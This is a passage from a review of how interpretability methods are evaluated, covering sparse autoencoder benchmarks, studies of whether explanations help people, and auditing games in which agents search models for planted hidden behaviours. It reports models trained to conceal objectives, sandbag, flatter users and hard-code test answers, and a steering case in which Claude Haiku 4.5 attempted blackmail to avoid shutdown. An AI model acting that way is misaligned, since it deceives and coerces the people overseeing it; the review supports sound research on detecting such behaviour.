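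The choice of data also affects which design looks best. Matryoshka SAEs recovered few of the true features in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, where features fire independently, but they came first in *SynthSAEBench*, where features form hierarchies. The Matryoshka design is meant to handle hierarchies, so each result partly reflects what the researchers assumed about features.

Chanin could not test automated interpretability or RAVEL this way, because artificial features have no text to describe and no language model to edit. He also ran another check on a real SAE, shuffling its decoder directions so that every feature still fired at the right time but added the wrong direction to the reconstruction.

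The automated interpretability score stayed at 0.790 and sae-probes at 0.881, while RAVEL fell from 0.697 to 0.290 and SCR from 0.208 to about zero. The most reliable score in the audit therefore measures only an SAE's encoder. SCR and TPP depend on both the encoder and the decoder, so dropping them leaves RAVEL as the only one of the six scores that would reveal a broken decoder.

### Does interpretability predict steering?

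Steering uses an SAE's decoder, which automated interpretability doesn't test. If somebody shuffled the decoder's directions, a "cake" feature would keep its accurate description, but turning it up would push the model towards some other subject. A real SAE's encoder and decoder train together, so a good encoder might still tend to come with a good decoder.

Wang and colleagues tested this with 90 SAEs, one for each combination of five designs, six sparsity levels and three language models. They steered with 100 features from each SAE, using ten instructions and six strengths. They used five of the instructions to choose the best strength and the other five to score it. They presented the results in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

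The tau-b of 0.298 between interpretability and steering has a 95% confidence interval of 0.159 to 0.419. Ignoring ties, this means the more interpretable of two SAEs would be better for steering between 58% and 71% of the time.

Part of this agreement could come from a third factor that affects both scores. For example, one language model might be both easier to explain and easier to steer. Wang and colleagues therefore grouped the SAEs by model, sparsity level or design, and calculated tau-b within each group.

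| What the SAEs in a group share | SAEs per group | Average tau-b | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 18 | 0.26 | −0.20 and 0.42 |
| Sparsity | 15 | 0.17 | −0.22 and 0.54 |
| Language model | 30 | 0.33 | 0.22 and 0.46 |

The paper describes this as varying one factor while holding the other two fixed, but the group sizes show that each group holds one factor fixed and varies the other two. A group of 18 contains one design at every sparsity level on every model. Each comparison therefore rules out one possible explanation and leaves two. A stricter test could use the same data to compare only the five SAEs that share both a model and a sparsity level, then average over the 18 such groups.

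Tau-b generally fell as the number of active features rose. It was 0.54 for the sparsest SAEs, with about 50 features active at a time, and 0.35 for those with about 80. It was 0.18 at both 160 and 320, −0.22 at 520 and −0.05 at 820. Only the first value is clearly different from zero, but the overall decline is more convincing than any single value. Researchers usually work with SAEs that have 20 to 200 active features, so interpretability may predict the usefulness of these SAEs better than the overall tau-b suggests.

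Noise probably also makes the relationship look weaker than it is. The average steering score was between 0.13 and 0.17 out of 2, so most features hardly steered at all. When scores are this close to zero, a few lucky or unlucky gradings can change which of two SAEs ranks higher.

Wang and colleagues then tried to select the features that steer well. They turned up one feature at a time, measured how much the model's confidence in its most likely next words changed, and ranked the features by the size of the change. Steering with selected features more than doubled the average score on all three models, to between 0.29 and 0.40. They report a 52.5% improvement over the best earlier selection method, though their average scores for the three models were 13% to 41% higher. For each SAE, they tried several subsets of features and kept the one that steered best, so some of the gain may be luck.

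They conclude that the link between interpretability and steering disappears once they select the best features, with a tau-b of −0.069. But that tau-b is for interpretability and the percentage by which selection improved each SAE's steering score, not the score after selection. If selection had doubled every SAE's score, interpretability could not predict the percentage gain, because it would be the same for all of them. The SAEs would still be in the same order, though, so tau-b between interpretability and steering would still be 0.298. The result shows that more interpretable SAEs don't gain more from selection, but it leaves open whether interpretability predicts steering among the selected features.

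### Choosing a single feature

Someone who wants to steer a model needs one good feature, and an SAE's average score is little help in finding it. Scores for individual features are much less stable than the averages. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored about 250 features per experiment on each of two language models. They varied the text corpus, the random sample of example passages, the model that writes the descriptions, and the wording of the descriptions.

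One of their four metrics, called detection, is similar to the SAEBench score. The table shows the share of the variation in detection scores that came from lasting differences between features. A share of 1 would mean that every feature kept its score.

| What changed | Pythia-160M | Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the description | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Model that wrote the description | 0.75 | 0.85 |
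| Collection of text | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Random draw of passages | 0.18 | 0.07 |

The ten best features from one random draw overlapped with the ten best from another about as much as would be expected by chance. A new draw from the same collection of text shouldn't affect which features rank best, although changing the collection reasonably could, since a feature for computer code may be hard to assess on Wikipedia.

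Chanin's finding that automated interpretability varies by only half a percent doesn't contradict this, because he averaged over 1,000 features. The average detection score on Pythia-160M in the newer study also stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of text. Search researchers also find that a metric can be a poor guide to one query but rank systems well over thousands.

Even the averages can't be compared reliably across papers, because a range of 0.03 is as large as many differences between SAEs. Van der Ben and colleagues found that SAE design accounted for at most 11% of the variation in any of their metrics. They compared only three SAEs per language model, so design might account for more of the variation in a more diverse set of SAEs.

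A description of where a feature fires may also leave out what the feature does. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) gives an example in which a model answers a question about the colour of grass. Two features with similar descriptions fired on the word "green". Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect. The second feature mostly feeds into later features involved in writing colours as numerical codes. When the researchers asked for the code for green, suppressing this feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

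The researchers tested whether such connections help predict which feature will steer the model. They collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature affected the answer to a given prompt. They then asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates. A score of 0 means Claude always ranked the right feature first, and random guessing gives 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Score |
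|---|---|
| Passages where it fires most strongly | 0.457 |
| The same, plus the words it directly promotes | 0.446 |
| Passages, plus the later features it connects to | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

In a group of four, this improves the right feature's average rank from about 2.4 to about 2.1, where guessing would give 2.5. The improvement is small and comes from very few groups, and Anthropic presents it as preliminary. The researchers also chose features that looked alike, which made the passages less informative than usual. The features came from a cross-layer transcoder, a method related to the SAE that approximates the computation inside a model's layers.

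Still, choosing the wrong feature could matter a great deal in safety work. The researchers tested several features related to desperation in a scenario where an AI assistant could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. Only one made Claude Haiku 4.5 attempt blackmail when they turned it up, and it was also the only one whose connections suggested acting on desperation rather than discussing it.

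### Random models and random features

If a high automated interpretability score shows that an SAE has found something a model learned, an SAE trained on a model that has learned nothing should score low. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the models' weights with random numbers and trained SAEs on the resulting activity.

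The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, but the trained version scored higher in the smallest ones. As a control, the researchers gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared, so that nothing in the activity reliably corresponded to any word. The scores fell to about chance.

The control helps explain the result. Even a random network usually responds differently to different words, so an SAE can find a feature that fires on one particular word. Such a feature is easy to describe, even though the network does nothing useful with it. Heap and colleagues could distinguish trained models from random ones by measuring how many different tokens each feature fires on. Features became less tied to single tokens in the later layers of trained models, but not of random ones, as one would expect if trained models build up more abstract concepts.

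Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model and randomised part of the SAE instead. Their results depend on how far the SAE's random decoder directions could move during training. For one SAE design, explained variance was 0.85 with full training, 0.79 when the directions had to stay close to their random starting points, and 0.58 when they could not move. For another design, the RAVEL score was about 0.73 with full training and between 0.57 and 0.62 with fixed directions. The close matches with fully trained SAEs reported in their abstract come mostly from the SAEs whose directions could move.

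Those directions could change more than "close to random" suggests. Each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Within that limit, a direction can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a feature it has to represent, while two random directions in the 2,304-dimensional space of Gemma-2-2B typically have a similarity of about 0.02. These SAEs could therefore learn a great deal, so their good scores are weak evidence that random features would do just as well.

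On sparse probing, by contrast, an SAE with fixed random decoder directions scored 0.70 at one sparsity level, the same as a fully trained SAE. But probing never uses the decoder, as Chanin's shuffling showed, and this SAE's encoder had trained normally. An SAE with a fixed random encoder scored 0.65, still well above the 0.50 expected from guessing. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that when an SAE has tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance.

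The automated interpretability score also has a higher floor than it seems to. SAEBench tests each description on 14 passages, ten of which it picks at random. If the feature fires on none of those ten, a judge that always predicts "doesn't fire" is right 71% of the time. Chanin gave an SAE a random encoder with the usual number of active features, and it scored 0.69, compared with 0.79 for the trained SAE. So the score distinguishes an SAE with a random encoder from a trained one, but the usable part of the scale is narrow.

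### Comparisons with simpler methods

A more direct way to judge usefulness is to compare SAEs on a real task with the methods people would otherwise use. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, did this for probing. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification datasets, such as whether a headline ran on the front page, and trained probes on the internal activations of Gemma-2-9B.

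They compared two imagined practitioners, who each try several methods, pick the one that does best on validation data and use it on new data. The first could choose from five standard methods, such as logistic regression on the raw activity. The second could also choose probes built from SAE features. With plenty of balanced data, the second picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets and did slightly worse overall than the first.

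The researchers expected SAEs to help more when data is poor, because a probe that starts from meaningful concepts should need fewer examples. But adding SAE probes made no meaningful difference when the researchers cut the training data to as few as two examples or made one answer much rarer than the other. When they deliberately mislabelled some examples, a standard probe did at least as well as an SAE probe. On eight datasets where the test examples differed from the training examples, for instance by being in another language, SAE probes often did worse than standard probes.

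There is a similar gap on artificial data. In *SynthSAEBench*, ordinary probes detected the true features with an average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.974, while the best SAE reached about 0.88. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that the features in this data are directions, as SAEs assume, so the gap can't be explained by that assumption being wrong. The probes did have some advantage, though, because only they were trained on the right answers.

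The 113 datasets later became the basis of sae-probes, which produced the most reliable SAE score in Chanin's audit. That score therefore measures performance on a task for which people have a better tool. It can still help researchers choose between SAEs, but a higher score doesn't mean anyone should use an SAE for probing.

SAEs have also done worse than simpler methods at steering. In 2025, Wu and colleagues introduced AxBench, the steering benchmark that Wang and colleagues used, and found that asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than steering with SAE features. They also got better results by steering with a direction calculated by subtracting the model's average activity on text without the concept from its average on text with it. Better feature selection has since narrowed the gap, but Wang and colleagues compared their method only with other ways of choosing SAE features.

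In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that SAEs had also done worse than simple probes at detecting harmful requests. The team decided to give SAE research a lower priority. A benchmark that only compares SAEs with each other could not have led to this decision, because the SAE that scores best might still do worse than a method the benchmark leaves out.

### Finding what nobody was looking for

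Probing and steering both start with a concept someone has already chosen. This favours simple methods, which can learn the concept directly from labelled examples. An SAE produces a list of features without anyone specifying what to look for. Its main value may therefore be in showing researchers something they didn't expect, which none of the task comparisons above measures.

There is some evidence that SAEs are useful. Kantamneni and colleagues cite one study in which SAEs helped to find and remove bias in classifiers, and another in which SAEs revealed undesirable features in a model trained to predict people's preferences. They note that each study looked at a single example in detail and that the comparisons with other methods varied in rigour.

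Their own attempts were less encouraging. SAEs at first seemed good at exposing misleading patterns and poor-quality labels in datasets, but the researchers then got similar results with simple methods. This doesn't fully refute the argument that SAEs are useful for discovery, since designing a simple method to find a problem is easier after an SAE has revealed it. A fairer test would give different tools to people who don't know what the problem is and see who finds it, as in studies where auditors look for a planted behaviour.

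## Do explanations that score well help the people who read them?

Automatic scores have mostly been poor predictors of how much an explanation helps people, and so have people's own ratings. But many of the experiments were small, so some scores may be better predictors than they appear. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers and small text models, so we can infer little from it about the features of large language models.

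### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, divided evaluations of explanations into three levels.

| Level | Who takes part | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | experts doing a real task | doctors diagnose patients with the help of an explanation |
| Human-grounded | lay people doing a simplified task | people predict what a model will output |
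| Functionally-grounded | nobody | a program counts how many features a model uses |

The automated interpretability score and the rest of SAEBench belong to the bottom level. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought this level was most appropriate once experiments with people had validated a score, but they also allowed it for immature methods and where such experiments would be unethical. They listed the question of which proxies suit which real tasks as an open problem. To answer it, they proposed a large table with a row for each real task, a column for each method, and people's performance in each cell. They acknowledged that this would be expensive because every cell needs its own experiment.

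Researchers have filled in few of the cells. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of methods for explaining language models, reports that researchers rarely evaluate at the top level, on real tasks, because it takes so long. Barez and colleagues still list "the proxy fidelity problem" among the field's open problems. Anyone who relies on a bottom-level score therefore assumes that it predicts performance on simplified tasks and that performance on those tasks predicts performance on real ones, and either assumption can be wrong.

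### Topic models

An early test of the first assumption used topic models, which find groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents. Each group is a topic, such as "play, film, movie, theater", and the model describes every document as a mixture of topics. Researchers usually scored these models by how well they predicted the words in new documents, but people used the models to explore large collections of documents, which only works if the topics make sense to the reader.

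Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009), in *Reading Tea Leaves*, compared three types of topic model, each with 50, 100 and 150 topics, on articles from the *New York Times* and Wikipedia. They showed online workers a topic's five most probable words and one intruder from another topic, and asked which word didn't belong. The intruder is easy to spot if the topic is coherent, meaning that its words belong together. For example, most people would pick "apple" from "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow". For one topic about politics, seven of the eight workers wrongly picked "taxis", which was one of the topic's own five words. In a second task, workers saw the beginning of a document with four topics and had to find the one that was irrelevant to it according to the model.

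The correlated topic model was usually best at predicting new documents. In five of the six combinations of collection and number of topics, it gave the words that actually appeared the highest average rank. But it did worst on both tasks with people. Across all the models, those that predicted better tended to have less coherent topics.

Some of this may be due to the test. The correlated topic model identifies topics that often occur together, so an intruder from a closely related topic could be hard to spot even if both topics are coherent. Chang and colleagues acknowledged this possibility. Spotting intruders is also a simplified task, and they didn't test whether people find documents more easily when given more coherent topics. They suggested creating an automatic score that approximates people's judgements. This would make coherence easier to measure, but the score would be even further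 removed from the task of finding documents.

### Measuring uplift

For an explanation, uplift is the difference it makes to people's accuracy:

uplift = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

An explanation can provide little uplift if people already predict the model's outputs well without it. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 90% of film reviews as positive or negative. Anyone who can tell a positive review from a negative one will predict 90% of its outputs without knowing how it works, so no explanation could add more than 10 percentage points. To avoid this, researchers can test people on equal numbers of cases where the model is right and wrong. Guessing the true label then predicts only 50% of the model's outputs, which leaves more room for an explanation to help.

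Hase and Bansal (2020) balanced their cases this way in *Evaluating Explainable AI*. They tested 32 undergraduates on two classifiers, one for film reviews and one that predicted whether a person earned over $50,000. In the first of two tests, students studied 16 examples of a model's behaviour and predicted its output for new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the same cases again. In the second, they saw an input and the model's output and predicted what the model would do after a change to the input, first without an explanation of the original output and then with one.

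The researchers made 20 comparisons, testing five kinds of explanation on each classifier and each test. Only two showed a significant uplift. LIME, which lists the words or facts that most influence an output, raised accuracy on the income data by 11 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 2 to 20. Explanations that show a similar training example raised accuracy on the second test by 10 points, with an interval of 1 to 18. If none of the explanations had any effect, one comparison in 20 would still be significant on average, so even these two results are uncertain. The intervals for the others are also wide, and most include a gain of 10 points.

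Students also rated how well each explanation showed why the model had produced its output. An explanation that combined four methods was among the highest rated, but its uplift was only 0.3 points on the income data and 3.8 on the reviews, neither significant. On the reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 (out of 7) was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. Hase and Bansal note that this result doesn't prove the ratings are uninformative, but it gives no reason to use ratings in place of a test.

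### Preference and trust

Predicting a model's output is itself a simplified task. People who use an AI system usually want to make a good decision, and they can ignore its explanations. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) compared the two situations in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*. Participants saw 24 photographs of meals, and a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time judged whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients. It explained its answers either by showing four similar meals or by listing the ingredients it had recognised. In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answer. In the other, 102 people made the decision themselves, and 65 of them had the AI's answer and both kinds of explanation.

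| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred by people predicting the AI's answer | 62% | 38% |
| Preferred by people making the decision | 37% | 63% |
| Correct predictions of the AI's answer | 64% | 64% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People's preferences reversed between the two experiments. Those making decisions also trusted the lists of ingredients more, although the lists made them worse at noticing the AI's mistakes. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people accepted the AI's answer because the lists took more effort to check. Another 11 people made the same decisions while thinking aloud, and eight of them preferred the similar meals, as people in the prediction experiment had. Talking about the explanations may have made them pay more attention, although 11 people are too few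 to be sure.

Accuracy on the prediction task was less misleading than preference. It did not differ between the two kinds of explanation, and neither did overall accuracy on the real decisions. But prediction accuracy did not reveal that one kind would leave people more vulnerable to the AI's errors, which could matter more than overall accuracy.

The explanations helped somewhat. People who saw them were right 74% of the time, compared with 68% for those who saw only the AI's answer and 46% for those without the AI. However, only 19 people saw the answer without an explanation, and the significance test appears to treat each person's 24 answers as independent, which would overstate the certainty. The researchers do report that repeating both experiments gave the same main results. Someone who always copied the AI would have been right 75% of the time, so people with explanations did no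 better than the AI alone.

Explanations can also raise trust when they shouldn't. People in this experiment trusted the AI more when it gave explanations, by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale. Buçinca and colleagues also cite a study in which participants trusted a biased model almost ten times as much when its explanations were misleading as when they truthfully revealed the bias. Misleading explanations could therefore rank first in a survey of users.

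### Heatmaps

Many image classifiers come with heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected the output. Researchers often score a heatmap by how well it overlaps with a box someone drew around the object. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) tested whether such scores predict how much heatmaps help people. In the study, 320 people looked at images with a classifier's label and confidence, and decided whether each label was right. Most also saw a heatmap or three similar training images. The table shows people's average accuracy.

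| Shown with the label and confidence | Everyday images | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Heatmap from GradCAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Heatmap from Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap made without the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

GradCAM's uplift on everyday images was 0.2 points. With about 32 people in each group, the true figure could be anywhere from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 4. A program that highlighted the most noticeable object without access to the classifier did about as well. On dog breeds, people did significantly worse with Extremal Perturbation or the similar images than with no explanation.

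A third of the test images had tiny alterations that made the classifier fail, and another third were ordinary images that it got wrong. When the researchers left out the altered images and weighted the rest by how often they occur in practice, heatmaps looked more useful. On everyday images, the classifier alone was 81% accurate, people who saw its confidence were 85% accurate, and people who also saw a heatmap were up to 89% accurate. How much an explanation helps therefore depends on the mix of cases as well as the explanation itself.

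The overlap scores correlated with people's accuracy at only 0.15 to 0.22 for GradCAM on everyday images, and between −0.12 and 0.07 elsewhere. Nguyen and colleagues calculated these correlations across 150 individual images, for only two heatmap methods. Accuracy for each image was very noisy because only two people had judged some of the images with a given heatmap. The result shows that a heatmap's score is a poor guide to whether it will help with a particular image, but the score might still identify the better of two methods on average, as relevance scores can for search engines.

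In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) compared six heatmap methods. They recruited 1,150 people and analysed results from 723 after screening. Participants studied a classifier's outputs with or without heatmaps, then predicted its outputs for new images. They saw no heatmaps during the test, because a heatmap can give away the answer without teaching anyone how the classifier works. Each person was in only one group, so practice could not inflate the uplift, as it could have in Hase and Bansal's study, where students always did the test without explanations first. Another group studied heatmaps unrelated to the classifier, to check whether people benefited just from having something extra to look at.

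Each of the three tasks used a different classifier. The first told huskies from wolves by the background, the second distinguished two plant families by their leaves, and the third often confused two species of fox. The table shows accuracy for three of the six methods after the last of three training sessions.

| | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No heatmap | 62.9% | 78.6% | 58.8% |
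| Unrelated heatmap | 61.4% | 80.2% | 48.5% |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1% | 82.4% | 54.1% |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0% | 86.3% | 61.4% |
| Saliency | 73.3% | 82.4% | 58.2% |

Grad-CAM raised people's accuracy by 21 points on huskies and wolves, which is large enough to matter in practice. But it didn't help significantly on leaves, and none of the six methods helped significantly on foxes. Colin and colleagues report usefulness as a ratio instead of a difference, which makes the same gain look larger when people start from a lower accuracy. A 10-point gain gives a ratio of 1.25 when accuracy rises from 40% to 50%, but 1.13 when it rises from 80% to 90%.

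They then compared usefulness with a standard faithfulness score, which measures how much removing the pixels that the heatmap marks as important lowers the classifier's confidence. The relationship was weak and possibly negative. With only six methods per task, a moderate positive relationship is still possible, but the results give no reason to choose heatmaps by this score.

Usefulness was more closely related to how different the highlighted parts of the two classes looked. Even a perfectly faithful heatmap can show that a classifier relies on a fox's ears without showing which feature of the ears matters, and people need that information. They can learn from a highlighted patch of snow behind a wolf, because snow is easy to recognise, but they learn very little from two similar pairs of ears.

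### Features of vision models

More recent studies have tested explanations of individual neurons and features. In *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), crowd workers evaluated 1,000 descriptions of neurons in vision models, at a cost of $720. The workers' answers ranked the five methods that produced the descriptions in the same order as an automated score did. This is one of the better results for a proxy, but the workers judged only how well the descriptions fitted the neurons, which is close to what the automated score measures. They did not use the descriptions for any other task. Methods based on large language models did no better than simpler ones, even though some of their descriptions were more detailed. One likely reason is that these methods look only at the images that activate a neuron most strongly, so their descriptions are too specific to cover the other images that activate it.

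In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) found a fault in an older test of features. People in that test saw images that activated a feature strongly and others that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images would activate it. The researchers replaced the strong examples with middling ones that gave almost no information about the feature. Accuracy should have fallen to 50%, but it was 60% for one model and 54% for another, probably because people used the weak examples to rule out the wrong answer.

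Subtracting these baselines changes which model looks more interpretable. In the original test, people scored 83% on the first model and 80% on the second, but their gains over the baselines were about 23 and 26 points. This difference is close to the margin of error, though even if it is noise, the first model no longer has a lead.

The researchers therefore designed a test in which people could not find the answer by ruling out wrong ones. People saw where a feature fired on several images, then clicked where they thought it would fire on a new one. Others described the feature in their own words. The analysis covered 377 people and SAE features from six vision models. Two were older models trained on labelled images, and four were foundation models, which learn from much larger collections of images and can be adapted to many tasks. Clicks were scored on a scale where chance is 50. They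 scored 86 for the older model similar in size to the foundation models, and between 71 and 80 for the foundation models.

A model's performance on vision tasks did not significantly predict how interpretable its features were. The correlation between the click score and performance was −0.48 for classifying images, −0.54 for dividing them into regions and 0.12 for recognising which parts belong to the same object. Colin and colleagues conclude that performance and interpretability are largely unrelated. But with six models, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.81 to be significant, so a moderate trade-off could also exist without showing up as significant in their data.

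Locality, the degree to which a feature's activity is concentrated in a small part of the image, did predict the click score, with a correlation of 0.91. (The paper calls this Spearman's rho, but with six models and no ties the closest possible values are 0.89 and 0.94, so it is probably a Pearson correlation.) The result makes sense, since it is easier to see what a feature responds to if it fires on a wheel than if it fires faintly across a whole street.

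The researchers tried about nine properties of the models, so the strongest correlation is probably somewhat too high. They also calculated locality from the same kind of heatmaps they used to score the clicks, which may have raised the correlation. But locality correlated at 0.82 with how closely different people's descriptions of a feature matched, a score that doesn't use heatmaps. Locality is therefore a promising proxy that can be computed without participants. The next step would be to test whether it predicts the scores of models outside the original six.

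People's confidence was again misleading. They were most confident when describing features from DINOv2, one of the foundation models, with an average of 3.68 out of 5, but DINOv2 came last on both clicks and agreement between descriptions.

### Features of language models

None of these experiments tested whether a description of a language model's feature helps a person do anything. One obstacle is finding suitable participants. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) points out that explanations of neurons are meant for the researchers and developers who build or analyse a model. The participants in its user study, which was on vision models, were online workers with proven skills in AI evaluation tasks.

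Language models are easier to use as readers than people, but they can predict a classifier's outputs without an explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the outputs of text classifiers. On several datasets, the models were right over 70% of the time given only the task and the class names, and explanations added little.

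The automated interpretability score has a similar weakness. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examines 1,001 scoring runs from Neuronpedia, a public website of model features and their descriptions. A simple rule that exploits the structure of the test passages and ignores the description beat the displayed score in 735 runs and fell below it in 89. A high score in such a test therefore doesn't show that the description helped even the language model reading it.

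To measure how much feature descriptions help people, researchers could give one group passages on which a feature fires, and another group the same passages with a description of the feature. Both groups would then predict where else the feature fires, or what happens when someone increases its activation. Without the first group, researchers might credit the description for what people can work out from the passages alone. They should also record how long people take, because a description that doesn't improve accuracy could still save time.

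## Do interpretability tools help an auditor find hidden behaviour?

Interpretability tools have helped auditors find some hidden behaviours, but in the largest tests most of the tools added little to what an auditor can learn by chatting with the model. Tools that did well on tests that were easier to run often failed to help auditors. Most of this evidence comes from behaviours that researchers trained into models on purpose, and the results depend heavily on how they did the training.

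### Auditing games

In an auditing game, auditors use a given set of tools to look for a planted behaviour without knowing what it is. Repeating the game with and without a tool gives the tool's uplift.

Much of the later work builds on a game that Marks and colleagues described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to seek high scores from the program that grades answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found the hidden objective. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were one of several techniques in the game, so the result doesn't show how much SAEs contributed.

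Auditing games with human teams produce too little data to measure how much a tool helps. Three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 20% to 99%, and a team that knows the answer can't replay the game. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one team look for models that deliberately underperform on tests. They say that one team and ten models are too few to estimate how often such an audit would succeed.

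Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the auditor, because it can start afresh as often as needed. They chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering every user, inventing citations about AI safety, or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained each behaviour into Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, using either example conversations or invented documents that described the behaviour. They then used one of two methods to train the model not to admit to the behaviour, which produced 56 models in total.

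The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it also had an extra tool. At the end of each run it listed ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them matched the planted behaviour. Each configuration had 896 runs, 16 per model.

| What the agent had | Successful runs |
|---|---|
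| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and one of three simple prompting tools | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Chat and an automated version of one of those tools | 51.6%, 53.2% and 58.0% |
| Chat and reports from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't use the model's internals. Of the tools that do, SAEs and the logit lens gave little benefit on any type of model. (The logit lens shows which words a model would predict if it stopped at an intermediate layer.) Steering with a different direction and activation oracles each did better than chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours. Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity.

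How a model was trained mattered as much as which tool the auditor used. The five tools that use a model's internal activity raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for models trained on documents and given the weaker training against admitting the behaviour. They lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points for models given the stronger training.

Even the best tool worked well on only half of the models. It succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups trained with documents, so it must have averaged only about 31% on the two groups trained with conversations. Sheshadri and colleagues think it suits the document-trained models because it prompts them in a format similar to their training data. An auditor of a real model would not know in advance whether the tool suited that model.

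SAEs did help in some cases. On one model with a hidden scepticism about laws to regulate AI, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and 8 of 16 with SAE features, which pointed it towards questions about AI policy. But it succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and 15 with each of two automated prompting tools. Comparing SAEs only with chat would not have shown that these other tools worked better.

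### From good evidence to a right answer

Sheshadri and colleagues describe a "tool-to-agent gap", in which a tool produces clear evidence of a behaviour but the agent is no more likely to find that behaviour. One reason is that agents often didn't use their tools. In two thirds of the runs where the agent had one of the simple prompting tools, it never tried it. The automated version reliably revealed certain behaviours, but agents with the simple version found them in only about 15% of runs.

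Noisy output also distracted agents from approaches that would have worked. Agents that read Petri's reports questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone. Half of these agents used their questions to pursue ideas from the reports, such as whether the model wanted to preserve itself, which was not one of the planted behaviours. The reports helped with some behaviours, such as a tendency to agree with mistaken users, which agents found in 41 of 64 runs with Petri and 17 without it. But agents found a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs with Petri, compared with 60 without it.

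Agents also failed to turn good evidence into the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that simply returned the expected test answers. Its SAE features included a closely related one for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding, and never tested for cheating.

This third problem helps explain why a quick proxy score can overstate a tool's usefulness. Running the full agent for every design decision was impractical, so Sheshadri and colleagues tuned their tools with two proxies. In one, a language model read a tool's output and guessed the behaviour straight away. In the other, a model that already knew the behaviour judged whether each piece of output was strong evidence for it. A judge that knows a model cheats on programming tests will see a feature about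 programming problems as a clue, but to an auditor without that knowledge, it is one of many features and could mean that the model has seen a lot of code.

The gap is roughly the opposite of the result of some search experiments, where people did about as well with a worse tool because they worked harder.

Sheshadri and colleagues chose the settings for SAEs and the logit lens using 12 models with six of the 14 behaviours. Those six behaviours also count towards the final results, which should have given the tools a slight advantage and makes their poor results more convincing. However, a more capable agent might have used the tools better, and the researchers expect the gap to narrow as agents improve.

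### Looking inside or asking better questions

A tool can also appear to help only because the auditor without it asked poor questions. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to distinguish this from real help. They trained 720 copies of a small Google model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten facts. Each copy followed a hidden rule that used between one and four of the facts. They trained some copies to explain their decisions truthfully, some to give a false explanation and some to give none.

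An agent saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one tool, and predicted 90 others. The table shows its average accuracy.

| Information besides the ten decisions | Models with no explanation | Models with a true explanation | Models with a false explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
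| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

When the model's explanations were truthful, asking for them worked better than any tool. Otherwise, only gradients and relevance patching reliably helped, and the gains were modest. Gradients estimate how much a small change to each part of the input would change the decision, and relevance patching is a refinement of the same idea. A simple program that voted among rules consistent with the ten decisions scored 77.1% on the models with no explanation, though it was given the form of the rules.

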